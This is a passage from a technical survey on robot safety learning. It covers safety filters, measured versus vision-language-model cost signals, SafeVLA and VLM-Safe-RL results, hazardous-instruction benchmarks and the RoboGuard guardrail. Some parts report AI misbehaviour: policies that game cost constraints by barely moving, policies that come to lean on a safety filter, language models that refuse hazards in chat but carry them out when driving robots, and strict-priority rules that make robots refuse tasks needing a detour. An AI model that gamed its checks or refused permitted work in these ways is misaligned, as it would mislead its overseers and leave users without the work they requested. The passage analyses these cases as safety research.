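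A cost model can recognise danger well and still not help a policy avoid it. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this with policies that can propose several different actions in the same situation. At each decision, a filter sampled up to 16 short action sequences and tried to execute a safe one. When the filter predicted outcomes with an exact copy of the simulator, the share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on LIBERO and a harder variant.

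Bolla then trained six critics on the simulator's labels. AUROC is the chance that a critic gives a random unsafe example a higher danger score than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across all situations, the critics' AUROC was between 0.778 and 0.864. Within a single situation, the five critics that received the proposed actions as input scored between 0.551 and 0.560. The sixth received only the situation, and no other critic had a higher overall score than its 0.864.

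A small invented example shows how both results can be true. The critic here sees only the situation.

| Situation | Unsafe options out of 16 | Critic's score for every option |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the vase | 0 | 0 |
| Near the vase | 8 | 0.5 |
| About to hit the vase | 16 | 1 |

This critic's overall AUROC is 0.94, but it gives all 16 options the same score in the middle situation, which is the only one that offers a real choice between safe and unsafe options.

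In Bolla's data, only 1,641 of 46,202 training decisions offered such a choice, so the critics had few examples to learn from. When the policy's first choice was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe option 56% of the time, compared with 39% for random picking. Learned models that predicted each option's outcome also ranked the options close to chance.

Small measurement errors have a similar effect on an exact model. When object positions were off by a median of 2.35 mm, the simulator still detected unsafe first choices with an AUROC of 0.95, but the share of cases in which it picked a safe alternative fell from 100% to 61%. Few robots can locate objects that precisely from camera images.

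The problem probably persists in training but is less severe, because a policy experiences the consequences of its actions and can learn which ones lead to dangerous situations. SafeDojo's safety head had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97, apparently across many different scenes, while its training method compares 16 attempts from the same start. Whole attempts should be easier to rank than single decisions because they differ more, but scoring the head within each group of 16 would be a better test.

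A simple fallback may matter more for a filter than better ranking. On one set of tasks, all 64 sampled options were unsafe in about 43% of the decisions where the policy's first choice was unsafe. Bolla's filter could then lift the arm straight up, or up and away from the nearest object. Using these two motions whenever the first choice looked unsafe, without ranking alternatives, came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety on one set of tasks and 3.5 points on another. That test still used the exact simulator to decide whether a lift would help. The full filter took 5 to 8 seconds for each decision where the first choice was unsafe. Whether a fast learned detector could trigger the same two motions equally well remains untested.

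## Combining semantic costs with measured costs

A kitchen robot has to keep its gripper off a knife blade and its cup away from a laptop in the same movement. A simulator or contact sensor can measure whether the gripper touches the blade, but judging whether the cup endangers the laptop takes a language or vision-language model, or a fast model distilled from one. Training then has to use two costs that differ in units, error rates and delays.

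### Four arrangements

Let $J_m$ be the expected total of the measured cost over an episode and $J_s$ the expected total of the semantic cost. The simplest arrangement is a weighted sum with one budget and one multiplier:

$$\max_\pi J_R \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_m J_m + w_s J_s \le d$$

Separate constraints give each cost its own budget, and therefore its own multiplier:

$$\max_\pi J_R \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_m \le d_m, \;\; J_s \le d_s$$

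A designer can also take the measured limits out of training and enforce them with a safety filter, so that only the semantic cost has a budget. The robot then executes the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal $a^\pi_t$:

$$a_t = \arg\min_a \|a - a^\pi_t\|^2 \;\text{ with }\; \dot{h}_m \ge -\alpha(h_m), \qquad \max_\pi J_R \;\text{ subject to }\; J_s \le d_s$$

Finally, the semantic score can act on the reward alone. If $s_t$ is high when the scene looks safe, the policy trains on

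$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \beta s_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_m \le d_m$$

Brunke and colleagues' filter for the cup of water puts semantic and geometric limits into one quadratic program and requires no training, so it fits none of these.

### One contact and twenty flagged steps

If the gripper touches the blade once in an episode and a judge flags 20 steps in which the cup is too close to the laptop, the total cost with equal weights is 21. A very different episode, in which the gripper touches the blade 21 times and the judge flags nothing, has the same cost.

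| Episode | Blade contacts | Flagged steps | Sum, equal weights | Sum, contact weighted 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One touch, cup near laptop | 1 | 20 | 21 | 70 |
| No touch, cup near laptop | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Hand resting on the blade | 21 | 0 | 21 | 1,050 |

With a budget of 25 and equal weights, all three comply. The constraint therefore doesn't favor the second over the third during training, and someone watching the total can't tell which rule the robot is breaking. Giving blade contact a weight of 50 separates them, but it also lets a policy trade one kind of violation for the other. A policy that never brings the cup near the laptop could touch the blade in every other episode and still average 25.

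The choice of units alone can determine whether the sum exceeds the budget. If the measured cost is the force of the touch in newtons, a 12 N touch gives 12 + 20 = 32, which is over budget. In kilonewtons, the same touch gives 0.012 + 20 = 20.012, which is within budget. The control rate also affects the sum. One second near the laptop counts as 20 flagged steps at 20 commands per second but 10 at 10 commands per second, while a contact counted once per event adds 1 at either rate.

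Scaling each cost before adding them removes the units, but a policy can still offset more of one cost with less of the other. With limits of 0.2 contacts and 10 flagged steps per episode, a designer could divide each cost by its limit and set the total budget at 2. A policy with no contacts and 20 flagged steps would meet that budget with twice the allowed number of flagged steps.

Separate constraints prevent this trade. If every episode in a round looks like the first row, both costs are over their limits and both multipliers rise. But with a step size of 0.01, the contact multiplier rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.008 and the semantic one by 0.01 × (20 − 10) = 0.1. At that pace, the semantic multiplier reaches 1 in 10 rounds and the contact multiplier in 125, so the units of each cost still affect how fast its multiplier grows. Dividing each gap by its budget reverses the order, and the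 contact multiplier then rises by 0.04 and the semantic one by 0.01.

Separate budgets also keep the judge's mistakes from using up the contact budget. The best judge in the eleven-model test would flag about 14 steps of a safe 300-step episode, so most of the twenty flags in this example could be false. If the two costs are summed, those flags count against the budget for touching the blade. With separate budgets, the semantic multiplier grows without limit while the contact multiplier settles, so the designer at least knows which signal to distrust.

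A filter that enforces the measured limits prevents the robot from touching the blade, provided the filter has the blade's location. If the policy proposes moving into the blade during training, and the software credits the reward from the filter's corrected action to the original proposal, the policy learns that moving into the blade is harmless. It will then depend on the filter, so removing or changing the filter later becomes dangerous. A small penalty on the size of each correction would discourage this dependence.

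Reward shaping gives the weakest protection. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a score that drops from 1 to 0 near the laptop, twenty flagged steps reduce the policy's reward by 2 units. If the shortcut over the laptop otherwise adds 3 units, the policy takes it every time, and no multiplier rises to increase the penalty.

### SafeVLA: costs from simulator state

SafeVLA is the standard example of training a vision-language-action model against measured costs. In the March 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues defined two costs. The object cost was 1 when the robot moved or turned one object beyond a threshold in a single step, and 2 when it disturbed two or more. The robot cost was 1 when the robot hit something that could damage its hardware. The current version replaces these with five categories of cost, each computed from the simulator's state by a short program.

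| Category | What the program flags |
|---|---|
| Corner | A collision in a place where little of the surrounding floor is reachable |
| Blind spot | A collision with an object the robot saw earlier but can't see now |
| Fragile collection | Contact that disturbs an object in a cluster of movable objects |
| Critical point | A disturbance of an object so unstable that a 0.2 N nudge would move it |
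| Dangerous equipment | Contact with an item on a list that includes gas, handsaws and grenades |

The program for critical points gently pushes every object in the simulator, records which ones move, and then puts everything back. No real robot could compute a cost this way, but the cost is needed only in training. The last category is semantic because someone decided which objects are dangerous, but the simulator can check for the listed objects exactly. None of the five categories would penalize holding a cup of water over a laptop.

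Zhang and colleagues started with SPOC, a model that had learned by imitation to do household tasks from two camera images and an instruction. It chooses among 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm or moving the arm 2 cm. They trained it further in simulated homes drawn from a set of 150,000, on three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and doing both. They set the budget at 20% of the final cost of FLaRe, an earlier method trained for task success alone. For finding an object, FLaRe's cost was 11.6, so the budget was about 2.3 per episode.

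Each update then used a blend of two estimates, $A_r$ for how much better than expected an action was for the reward and $A_c$ for how much worse it was for the cost:

$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1 + \lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the task counts, while at $\lambda = 3$ the reward has a quarter of the weight and the cost three quarters. The division keeps the updates from growing as $\lambda$ rises. Cost usually fell below the budget within about a million steps, and the remaining 14 million steps (24 million for the combined task) mostly improved task performance.

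SafeVLA formulates the problem with a separate budget and multiplier for each cost category. In the training details, though, Zhang and colleagues add the five costs with equal weight and use a single multiplier.

The next table gives the success rate and average cost per episode. The fixed-penalty version multiplied the cost by a constant weight and subtracted it from the reward.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
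|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82%, cost 12.4 | 75%, cost 4.8 | 87%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91%, cost 7.1 | 92%, cost 7.5 | 93%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 61%, cost 43.4 | 45%, cost 18.2 | 64%, cost 8.1 |

The fixed penalty was too strong for two of the tasks, where success dropped, and had no effect on the third. Zhang and colleagues also tried several other fixed weights, and none that met the cost limit matched the multiplier's success rate, which is the main argument for adjusting the weight automatically.

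Zhang and colleagues report an overall cost reduction of 83.58%. This figure is based on the summed costs of the three tasks, so the combined task has the most weight because it accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total. Averaging the three reductions instead gives 87%.

A breakdown by category shows the weakness of a sum. It appears to cover the task of finding an object.

| Category | Starting model | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
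|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |

The improvement Zhang and colleagues describe is consistent across all five categories relative to the starting model, but contact with dangerous equipment was three times as frequent as under FLaRe. If the figures average the 200 test homes, the difference is 13 flagged steps against 4, which one bad episode could explain. The multiplier responds only to the total cost, so it could not have reacted to this difference. Corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost, so nearly all the penalty in training was for bumping into furniture. A collision with a grill counts the same as a collision with a wall, and Zhang and colleagues leave weighting by severity to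 future work.

Other tests suggest that SafeVLA learned something fairly general about collisions. When the task was impossible, FLaRe's cost was 71.7 per episode, compared with 14.6 for the starting model and 2.2 for SafeVLA. Replacing words in the instructions with synonyms raised FLaRe's cost from 12.4 to 41.5, but SafeVLA's only from 1.9 to 2.5. Repainting walls and floors affected SafeVLA more, nearly doubling its cost on the combined task. The variety of the training homes also mattered a lot, because a policy can't learn from a cost it never incurs. The same procedure in simple one-room scenes, without the dangerous arrangements, gave a cost of 5.0 and a success rate of 65% on finding an object, which is worse than the fixed penalty in the full homes.

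The evidence from a real robot is limited. The team ran a trained policy on a two-armed robot and published videos of it avoiding obstacles, but no failure rates.

*ShieldVLA* uses a safety critic to estimate which states are still safe. Training maximises reward inside that region and works only on recovery near its edge, which avoids trading reward off against cost at every step. The critic learns from scores that a VLM assigns according to a rubric, so nobody has to write cost programs. Across five benchmarks, its cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average and its success rate was 0.13 higher. These gains are surprisingly large given how many violations VLM judges miss. One possible reason is that a critic trained on many scores averages out some of the judge's random errors.

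### CLIP scores beside a measured cost

*ShieldVLA* relies on a semantic score, which SafeVLA lacks. Tetteh and Fleming's VLM-Safe-RL combines a semantic score with a cost measured in simulation, and they measured what each part of the method contributed. The method starts from ordinary training with a multiplier, using a collision cost from the simulator and a budget of 25. CLIP compares images with four captions of good driving, such as "the car is navigating traffic safely with proper spacing", and four of bad driving, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The method converts the average similarity $u$ to each group into a score between 0 and 1, $(u+1)/2$.

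The good-driving score $s^+_t$ shapes the reward:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + 0.1\,\kappa_t\, s^+_t, \qquad \kappa_t = \left|\frac{2}{1+e^{-100 m_t}} - 1\right|$$

Here $m_t$ is the similarity to the good captions minus the similarity to the bad ones. The factor $\kappa_t$, called the confidence gate, is near 0 when the two similarities are about equal and near 1 when they are far apart. It depends on the absolute value of $m_t$, so it is also near 1 when a picture clearly matches the *bad* captions. The bad-driving score $s^-_t$ enters the multiplier update and does not change the collision cost.

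Tetteh and Fleming compared the method with the same training without CLIP, in the driving simulator MetaDrive and in a task where a car must reach a goal among obstacles. They called an episode a catastrophe if its collision cost exceeded 100, which is four times the budget.

| Setting | Runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
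| MetaDrive, medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Reaching a goal | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

Catastrophes fell in nine of ten matched pairs of runs in the hard setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest map. They rose in all three pairs in the easy setting, though three pairs are too few to reach significance in an exact test. Tetteh and Fleming found no explanation for the increase. A designer who had tested only the hard setting would have adopted a change that may more than double the catastrophe rate on quiet roads.

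Even the improvement in the hard setting is uncertain. A second batch of five runs with the same settings had a catastrophe rate of 27.6% there, which would reduce the improvement from 12 percentage points to 4. In the easy setting, the second batch's rate was 25.2%, still well above 14.0%. An earlier evaluation, which used random traffic and different runs, showed a large benefit in the medium setting and almost none in the hard one. All the test scenes also came from the pool used in training.

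The content of the captions may not matter. Replacing them with a generic pair, "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", gave 22.2% in the hard setting, close to the original. In sampled videos from that setting, the gate was above 0.9 in 93% of frames. With a typical score of 0.62, the bonus was therefore around 0.06 in most steps, whatever was happening on the road. If reaching the destination ends an episode, a steady bonus also rewards the car for taking longer to get there.

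### A budget that moves by a thousandth

The multiplier update compares the average collision cost $\hat{J}_C$ with the budget and adds a term for the average bad-driving score $\bar{s}^-$:

$$g = (\hat{J}_C - d) + \eta_2\,(\bar{s}^- - \tau)$$

The multiplier rises when $g$ is positive and falls when it is negative. The weight $\eta_2$ was 0.01 and the reference level $\tau$ was 0.5. Once the multiplier has settled at some value above zero, $g$ must be zero, and solving for the cost gives

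$$J_C^* = d + \eta_2\,(\tau - \bar{s}^-)$$

So the score acts as a change to the budget. On a simulated race track, the average score was 0.624, which gives

$$J_C^* = 25 + 0.01 \times (0.5 - 0.624) = 24.99876$$

The budget tightens by about 0.0012. One unit of cost is one step of contact, so the tighter budget allows one fewer step of contact in roughly 800 episodes.

A larger weight wouldn't make the term much more useful, because the score hardly varies. A weight of 8 would tighten the budget by one unit, but the designer could get the same effect by lowering the budget from 25 to 24. In one set of 180 race-track episodes, the score's standard deviation from step to step was 0.0065, so even at a weight of 8 a typical fluctuation would amount to 0.05 units. The score also never reached the reference level of 0.5, which requires a similarity of zero. CLIP's similarities in these images stayed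 around 0.25, so the term always pushed in the same direction.

The training logs are consistent with the algebra. The software updates the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so its first step depends only on the sign of $g$. One run began 45 units over budget and another 150, yet the first step raised the multiplier from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. The score could have changed that step only by flipping the sign of $g$. In 8,572 rounds of training from 189 runs, it never reversed the sign of a nonzero gap. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the updates without the score, no multiplier changed by more than 0.0004, so this term doesn't explain the improvement in the hard setting.

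### No warning before contact

A camera-based score is appealing because it might rise before a collision, when the measured cost is still zero. Averaging the score over a round removes this advantage, even if the score is perfect. Suppose a detector outputs 1 in each of the 20 steps before a crash and 0 at all other times. With ten crashes in a round of 20,000 steps, its average is 200/20,000 = 0.01. A useless detector that outputs 1 only in the 20 steps *after* each crash has the same average. Both lead to the same multiplier, which then applies equally to every step of the next round. A score has to enter training step by step, as a cost or as part of the reward, to keep its timing.

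The reward bonus in VLM-Safe-RL is added at each step, so it could signal upcoming contact if CLIP's output predicted it. To test whether it does, Tetteh and Fleming took 180 race-track episodes from each of two policies and labeled each contact-free step by whether contact followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps are 1.6 seconds). They computed the AUROC, which is above 0.5 if a signal tends to be higher at steps soon followed by contact than at other contact-free steps.

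All 96 values for the CLIP signals were between 0.149 and 0.497. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 0.512 to 0.614, because contacts tended to come late. The bad-driving score was on average *lower* when a crash was near, which fits the finding in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* that such scores mostly track whether the picture looks like a car on a track. Inverting the signals didn't solve the problem. The gate, inverted and measured relative to each episode's own average, reached 0.58 at best, below the 0.60 minimum the team had set in advance. The team didn't run this test in MetaDrive, so a warning effect in the hard setting is still possible, though unlikely.

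The lower cost also came partly from the car moving less. In the hard setting, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no collision cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it. Most of these came from two of the ten runs, in which the car had apparently learned to avoid collisions by moving very little.

On the race track the problem was worse. In 1,000 test episodes with six methods, no car completed even the first of seven stages. Training without a constraint produced the longest drives and an average cost of 342, while the method with CLIP covered less than half the distance at a cost of 16. Average cost and average progress had a correlation of 0.99 across the six methods, though the two methods with the longest drives account for much of it. The method with CLIP had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, which was lower than the 18.3% for one version of the baseline but higher than the 2.5%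 for another with more closely matched settings.

Reward shaping can hide this in the training logs. In one race-track configuration, the CLIP bonus made up 63.6 of the average logged reward of 63.9 per episode.

### When the judge and the sensor disagree

When a force sensor registers contact and the judge detects none, the sensor's reading should usually take precedence for a rule about touching, since judges are weakest at detecting contact hidden behind the gripper. Qu and colleagues applied the same principle to driving by capping the VLM's safety score whenever the simulator measured high danger. But a wrist sensor detects force without identifying the object. A reading of 3 N could come from contact with the blade or with the chopping board under it, and distinguishing the two still requires a map or a judge.

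If the judge flags the cup above the laptop and no sensor has registered anything, the judge may well be right. The robot breaks this rule without touching anything, so a contact reading of zero is no evidence either way. A system that let sensors overrule the judge as a general rule would discard the violations it needs the judge to detect.

Which signal should win therefore depends on the rule, and a designer can write that down in advance. For each rule, let $n_t$ be 1 if the sensors leave a violation possible and 0 if they rule it out, and let $u_t$ be 1 if they prove one. With the judge's verdict $s_t$, the cost is

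$$c_t = \max(u_t,\; n_t s_t)$$

For "never touch the blade" in a simulator, $n_t$ and $u_t$ both equal the contact reading, so the judge has no influence. For the cup and the laptop, a sensor can rule out a violation by showing that the gripper is empty, and a sudden loss of weight above the laptop proves a spill.

| Situation | $n_t$ | $u_t$ | Judge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty gripper above the laptop | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
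| Full cup above the laptop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full cup above the laptop, judge misses it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup loses 50 g above the laptop, judge misses it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the gripper is empty in 80% of steps and false alarms are spread evenly across steps, the veto alone cuts the false cost of a safe 300-step episode from 14.4 to about 2.9. The third row shows errors that sensors can't correct.

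A veto also makes a broken sensor dangerous. If the gripper's sensor is stuck on "empty", the cost stays at zero however often the judge flags a risk. The software should apply the veto only while the sensor passes simple checks, such as registering extra weight when the arm lifts the cup. Repeated flags from the judge while the sensor reads "empty" are a reason to inspect the sensor.

### Auditing labels with measured events

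Designers can use measured events to check the semantic labels without anyone labelling images. Suppose a simulator logs 40 contacts with the blade and the judge flagged 22 of them. Its recall on this rule is 55%, give or take 15 points. Sorting the contacts by whether they were visible to the camera is more informative. If the judge caught 20 of the 25 visible contacts but only 2 of the 15 hidden ones, the designer knows to replace the labels for hidden contacts with sensor readings. Repeating the count as the policy changes takes little extra work, since the simulator logs every contact anyway.

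This works less well for rules that don't involve contact. A drop in the cup's weight can reveal a spill, and the designer can check whether the judge flagged the frames just before it. But a cup that passes over the laptop without spilling breaks the rule and leaves no event to check. If tilted cups are easier to recognise than level ones, an audit based on spills would overstate the judge's recall, so people still need to label a random sample of carries.

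Zhang and colleagues ran a related audit of their own cost programs. They gave GPT-4 the simulator's logs of unsafe events and asked it to propose new categories, such as getting stuck in doorways or knocking objects down. The original five programs had already flagged between 95% and 100% of the violations in each new category. This is reassuring about collisions, but the audit doesn't measure false alarms, so a program that flagged every step would score 100%. GPT-4 also worked from the same kind of log as the programs. If the robot held a cup of water over a laptop without touching anything, the log would contain no accident for GPT-4 to find.

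## When the instruction and the safety rule conflict

A safety cost can show that an instruction would break a rule, but not what the robot should do instead. The right response depends on whether the danger comes from how the robot would do the task, one part of the task, or the request itself.

| Conflict | Instruction | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A safe route exists | "Bring me the water", with an open laptop in the way | Detour: carry the cup around the laptop |
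| Only part of the task is safe | "Put the oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open" | Partial completion: move the mitt, leave the oven off and explain why |
| The request is the hazard | "Pour the water onto the laptop" | Refusal |

The oven request is adapted from *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026). *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists pouring water on a laptop among its scenarios for testing robot policies.

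A safety filter can't distinguish these cases, because it only corrects motion. If someone asks the robot to put water on the laptop, the arm stops at the edge of the forbidden region, which protects the laptop but doesn't tell the person why the arm stopped. A VLA that outputs only movements can't explain its behavior either. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, therefore counts a VLA as declining if its gripper stays within 3 cm of its starting point and touches nothing. A policy that failed to start would meet the same test, so the benchmark also includes safe scenes in which the robot should act.

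### Does it help to put the rule in the prompt?

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot finds a safe but less direct solution when its instruction mentions the danger. Each of the 97 simulated tasks has at least one such solution and a more direct, unsafe one. In one task, the robot has to put a coffee can on a plate, but a white bottle is resting on the can. If the robot moves the can straight away, the bottle falls. An ordinary success check still passes the run because the can reaches the plate.

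In 27 tasks the hazard is present from the start, as with the bottle. In 40 it arises during the movement, for example when the arm carries a dumbbell past a pair of glasses. The other 30 concern what the robot leaves behind, such as an orange that rolls off its plate.

The team gave four policies three versions of each instruction. The default version contained only the task, and the generic version added a request to work safely and avoid unnecessary hazards. The specific version described the hazard and the precaution, in this case that the bottle was resting on the can and had to be moved first. Every policy attempted every task 30 times with each version. "Unsafe" in the table means the share of all runs that completed the task but broke its safety condition.

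| Policy | Success, default | Unsafe, default | Success, generic | Unsafe, generic | Success, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano Policy | 52.2% | 37.1% | 53.4% | 38.1% | 38.5% |
| π0.5 | 41.3% | 29.8% | 42.1% | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| DreamZero | 30.9% | 20.2% | 28.9% | 18.9% | 16.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 10.6% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Average | 33.7% | 23.9% | 33.7% | 23.6% | 22.0% |

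The generic request made almost no difference. The specific instruction reduced unsafe successes to 16.1% of runs on average, but it also reduced safe successes from 9.8% to 5.9%. The share of successes that were unsafe stayed close to 70% throughout (71%, 70% and 73%), so the specific instruction made the policies worse at the task without making them more careful.

The specific instruction affected the three groups of tasks differently. Violations involving the final state fell from 52% to 46% of runs. Those involving a hazard present at the start stayed at about 91%, so telling the robot to move the bottle first hardly ever made it do so. Violations during the movement rose from 68% to 78%. One possible reason is that naming a fragile object draws the arm towards it. Another is that long conditional instructions are unlike the short commands that such policies usually learn from.

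These policies had no training on the benchmark's tasks, and a policy trained to follow warnings might do better. Language models that write plans respond more to written rules, as GPT-4 did in the safety-chip experiment, but they don't follow them reliably.

Finding a detour also requires planning ahead, because a safe move can still leave no safe way to finish the task. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) present a method that handles this without retraining the policy. When an alarm signals trouble, the method re-ranks the policy's candidate actions to favour those that keep a safe finish possible. It lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% across six test settings, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's.

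### Recognising a hazardous request

*LIBERO-Safety* includes a suite on whether a model refuses hazardous instructions. The model receives a still image and an instruction and decides whether the action is safe. The suite has five tasks at each of three levels:

- Explicit harm, where the instruction openly asks for damage.
- Violations of physical common sense hidden in an ordinary-sounding request.
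- Contextual traps, where the danger depends on something else in the scene.

| Model | Explicit harm refused | Common-sense hazards refused | Contextual traps refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| RynnBrain-CoP | 56% | 72% | 36% |

Both models accepted most of the contextual traps, but each level has only five tasks, so a single task is worth 20 points. RoboBrain's scores are all multiples of 20, as they would be if it gave the same answer in all ten trials of each task. The score counts only refusals of hazardous instructions, so a model that refused every instruction would get 100%. The eight policies in the benchmark's physical safety tests were not run on this suite.

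*HazardArena* tests policies that move a robot, and it pairs each hazardous task with safe ones that require the same movements. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one version and on a stove in the other. A policy that succeeds with the tray but not the stove may have detected the danger, whereas one that fails at both probably can't perform the movements. Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the robot reached the point where harm was imminent, such as holding a cup over a device, because a policy that drops the cup at the last moment hasn't refused the task.

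They trained four policies on 1,000 demonstrations, all of safe tasks. As the policies got better at these tasks, they also got better at the hazardous versions, which were not in the training data. The next table shows averages over ten pairs of tasks for the policy π0, before and after the team added an equal number of refusal demonstrations. In a refusal demonstration, the robot begins the task, approaches the danger and then returns to its starting position.

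| Training of π0 | Safe tasks completed | Hazardous tasks completed | Harm at least imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| Refusals added | 36% | 4% | 6% |

On a real arm, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous objects, the refusal demonstrations cut the completion rate for hazardous tasks from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same. The effect was much larger than that of any prompt in *SafeStage*. But the refusal demonstrations apparently came from the same kinds of task as the test, so the result doesn't show that the robot would refuse an unfamiliar hazard. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs of tasks that look alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one.

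Large language models can recognise many hazardous requests and still carry them out. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), models refused 84% of hazardous requests in a text conversation that described the models as controlling a robot. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused only 18–25%, depending on the method of control. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text, but none in 201 trials on a physical robot. The text conversations included the same list of objects, so missing information doesn't explain the difference. A designer therefore can't rely on a model's refusals in chat, and needs a separate check before the robot moves.

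What that check receives as input matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-32B decide whether to let a policy proceed.

| Input to the judge | Hazardous tasks stopped | Safe tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Text and image | 83% | 14% |
| Text only | 92% | 25% |
| Image only | 24% | 13% |

The judge could stop most of these tasks from the text alone because the instruction usually names both the object and the danger, as in inserting a fork into a power strip. The image mainly helped the judge avoid stopping safe tasks. Even with both inputs, the judge stopped none of the tasks that would damage or lose someone's property, such as throwing away valuables.

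Text guards do much worse when the instruction only implies the harm. Karne and Balaji found this with ordinary tasks requested for harmful reasons. They point out that a camera may not help in such cases, because the people or animals at risk may not be in view.

### Three ways to rank the demands

Once the robot has recognised a conflict, it needs a way to weigh the task against the rule. With $J_R$ as the total reward and $J_C$ as the total cost, the main options are:

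- **Strict priority:** find the lowest achievable $J_C$, then maximise $J_R$ among the options that achieve it.
- **Budget:** maximise $J_R$ subject to $J_C \le d$.
- **Penalty:** maximise $J_R - wJ_C$ with a fixed weight $w$.

In this invented example, a robot must deliver a cup of water. Each step above the laptop counts as 1 toward a budget of 5 per delivery, and the penalty weight is 0.2.

| Option | Reward | Steps above the laptop | Reward minus penalty |
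|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 10 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Across one corner | 8 | 4 | 7.2 |
| All the way round | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under strict priority, the robot goes all the way around. The budget allows it to cut across the corner, which earns more reward. Under the penalty, the robot goes straight over the laptop because the time saved is worth more than the 2.4 units it loses.

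The penalty's weight determines the robot's route. Between 0.25 and 0.75 the robot cuts the corner, and above 0.75 it goes all the way round. A penalty therefore suits harms the owner would accept to save time, such as a few drops on the worktop.

Under a budget on the *average* cost, as in training with a multiplier, the robot would even earn more reward by occasionally flying straight over the laptop. Flying over it in one delivery out of eight and cutting the corner in the other seven gives an average cost of exactly 5 and an average reward of 8.25, slightly higher than the reward from always cutting the corner.

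Strict priority has the opposite weakness. If a chair blocks the long way round, staying put is the only option that doesn't break the safety rule, so the robot refuses a task that needed a detour. A judge that wrongly flags a single step on the long route can have the same effect, because staying put again counts as the safest option. Even the best judge in the eleven-model test raises so many false alarms that a robot giving it strict priority would hardly ever move. Strict priority makes most sense for rules that the robot can check reliably, such as a rule against touching a blade. For a rule that relies on a model's judgment, a budget set above the expected number of false alarms is more practical, though it also allows some real violations.

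### RoboGuard: general rules for a particular scene

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, applied strict priority to robots whose plans come from a language model. Their system, RoboGuard, starts from a few general rules written by the designer, much like a short robot constitution. It then works as follows:

1. A separate language model receives the rules, a list of the robot's possible actions, and a map of the objects and regions found so far.
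2. It reasons about what each rule means in this scene and writes the result in linear temporal logic.
3. Software translates the robot's proposed plan into the same terms.
4. An automaton checks the plan. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot carries it out. If not, the safety formulas take its place.

"Do not physically harm anyone" might become a ban on driving up to a person on the map. In another example, the model reasons that the robot shouldn't block a doorway and must leave immediately if it goes there. The formula it writes is

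$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\text{goto(doorway)} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\neg\,\text{goto(doorway)}\bigr)$$

This formula is weaker than the reasoning, because $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". A robot that stood in the doorway for an hour and then left would satisfy it.

RoboGuard stopped nearly all unsafe plans in simulation and all of them in a smaller trial with a real robot, and it didn't block any of the safe tasks. Without step-by-step reasoning, about three times as many unsafe plans got through, because the model missed some rules and wrote others incorrectly.

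The rules change with the map, so a formula about people appears only when the robot detects somebody, and a person the camera misses has no protection. Ravichandran and colleagues name this dependence on an accurate, up-to-date map as a main limitation. They add that temporal logic may not suit systems whose safety depends on continuous motion. A cup tilting in a gripper would be an example.

The guarantee also covers only the formulas, not the intentions behind them. When Taheri and colleagues tested RoboGuard, every harmful plan that got through did so because a formula was wrong. For the request to leave the oven on with its door open, the model wrote $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{switchoff(oven)}$, which forbids switching the oven off.

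### Doing the safe part

Ravichandran and colleagues say RoboGuard follows the user's preferences as far as safety allows. But the published algorithm returns either the whole plan or only the safety formulas, so if the oven makes a plan unsafe, the robot doesn't move the mitt either. Taheri and colleagues designed RuleGraph to preserve the rest of the task.

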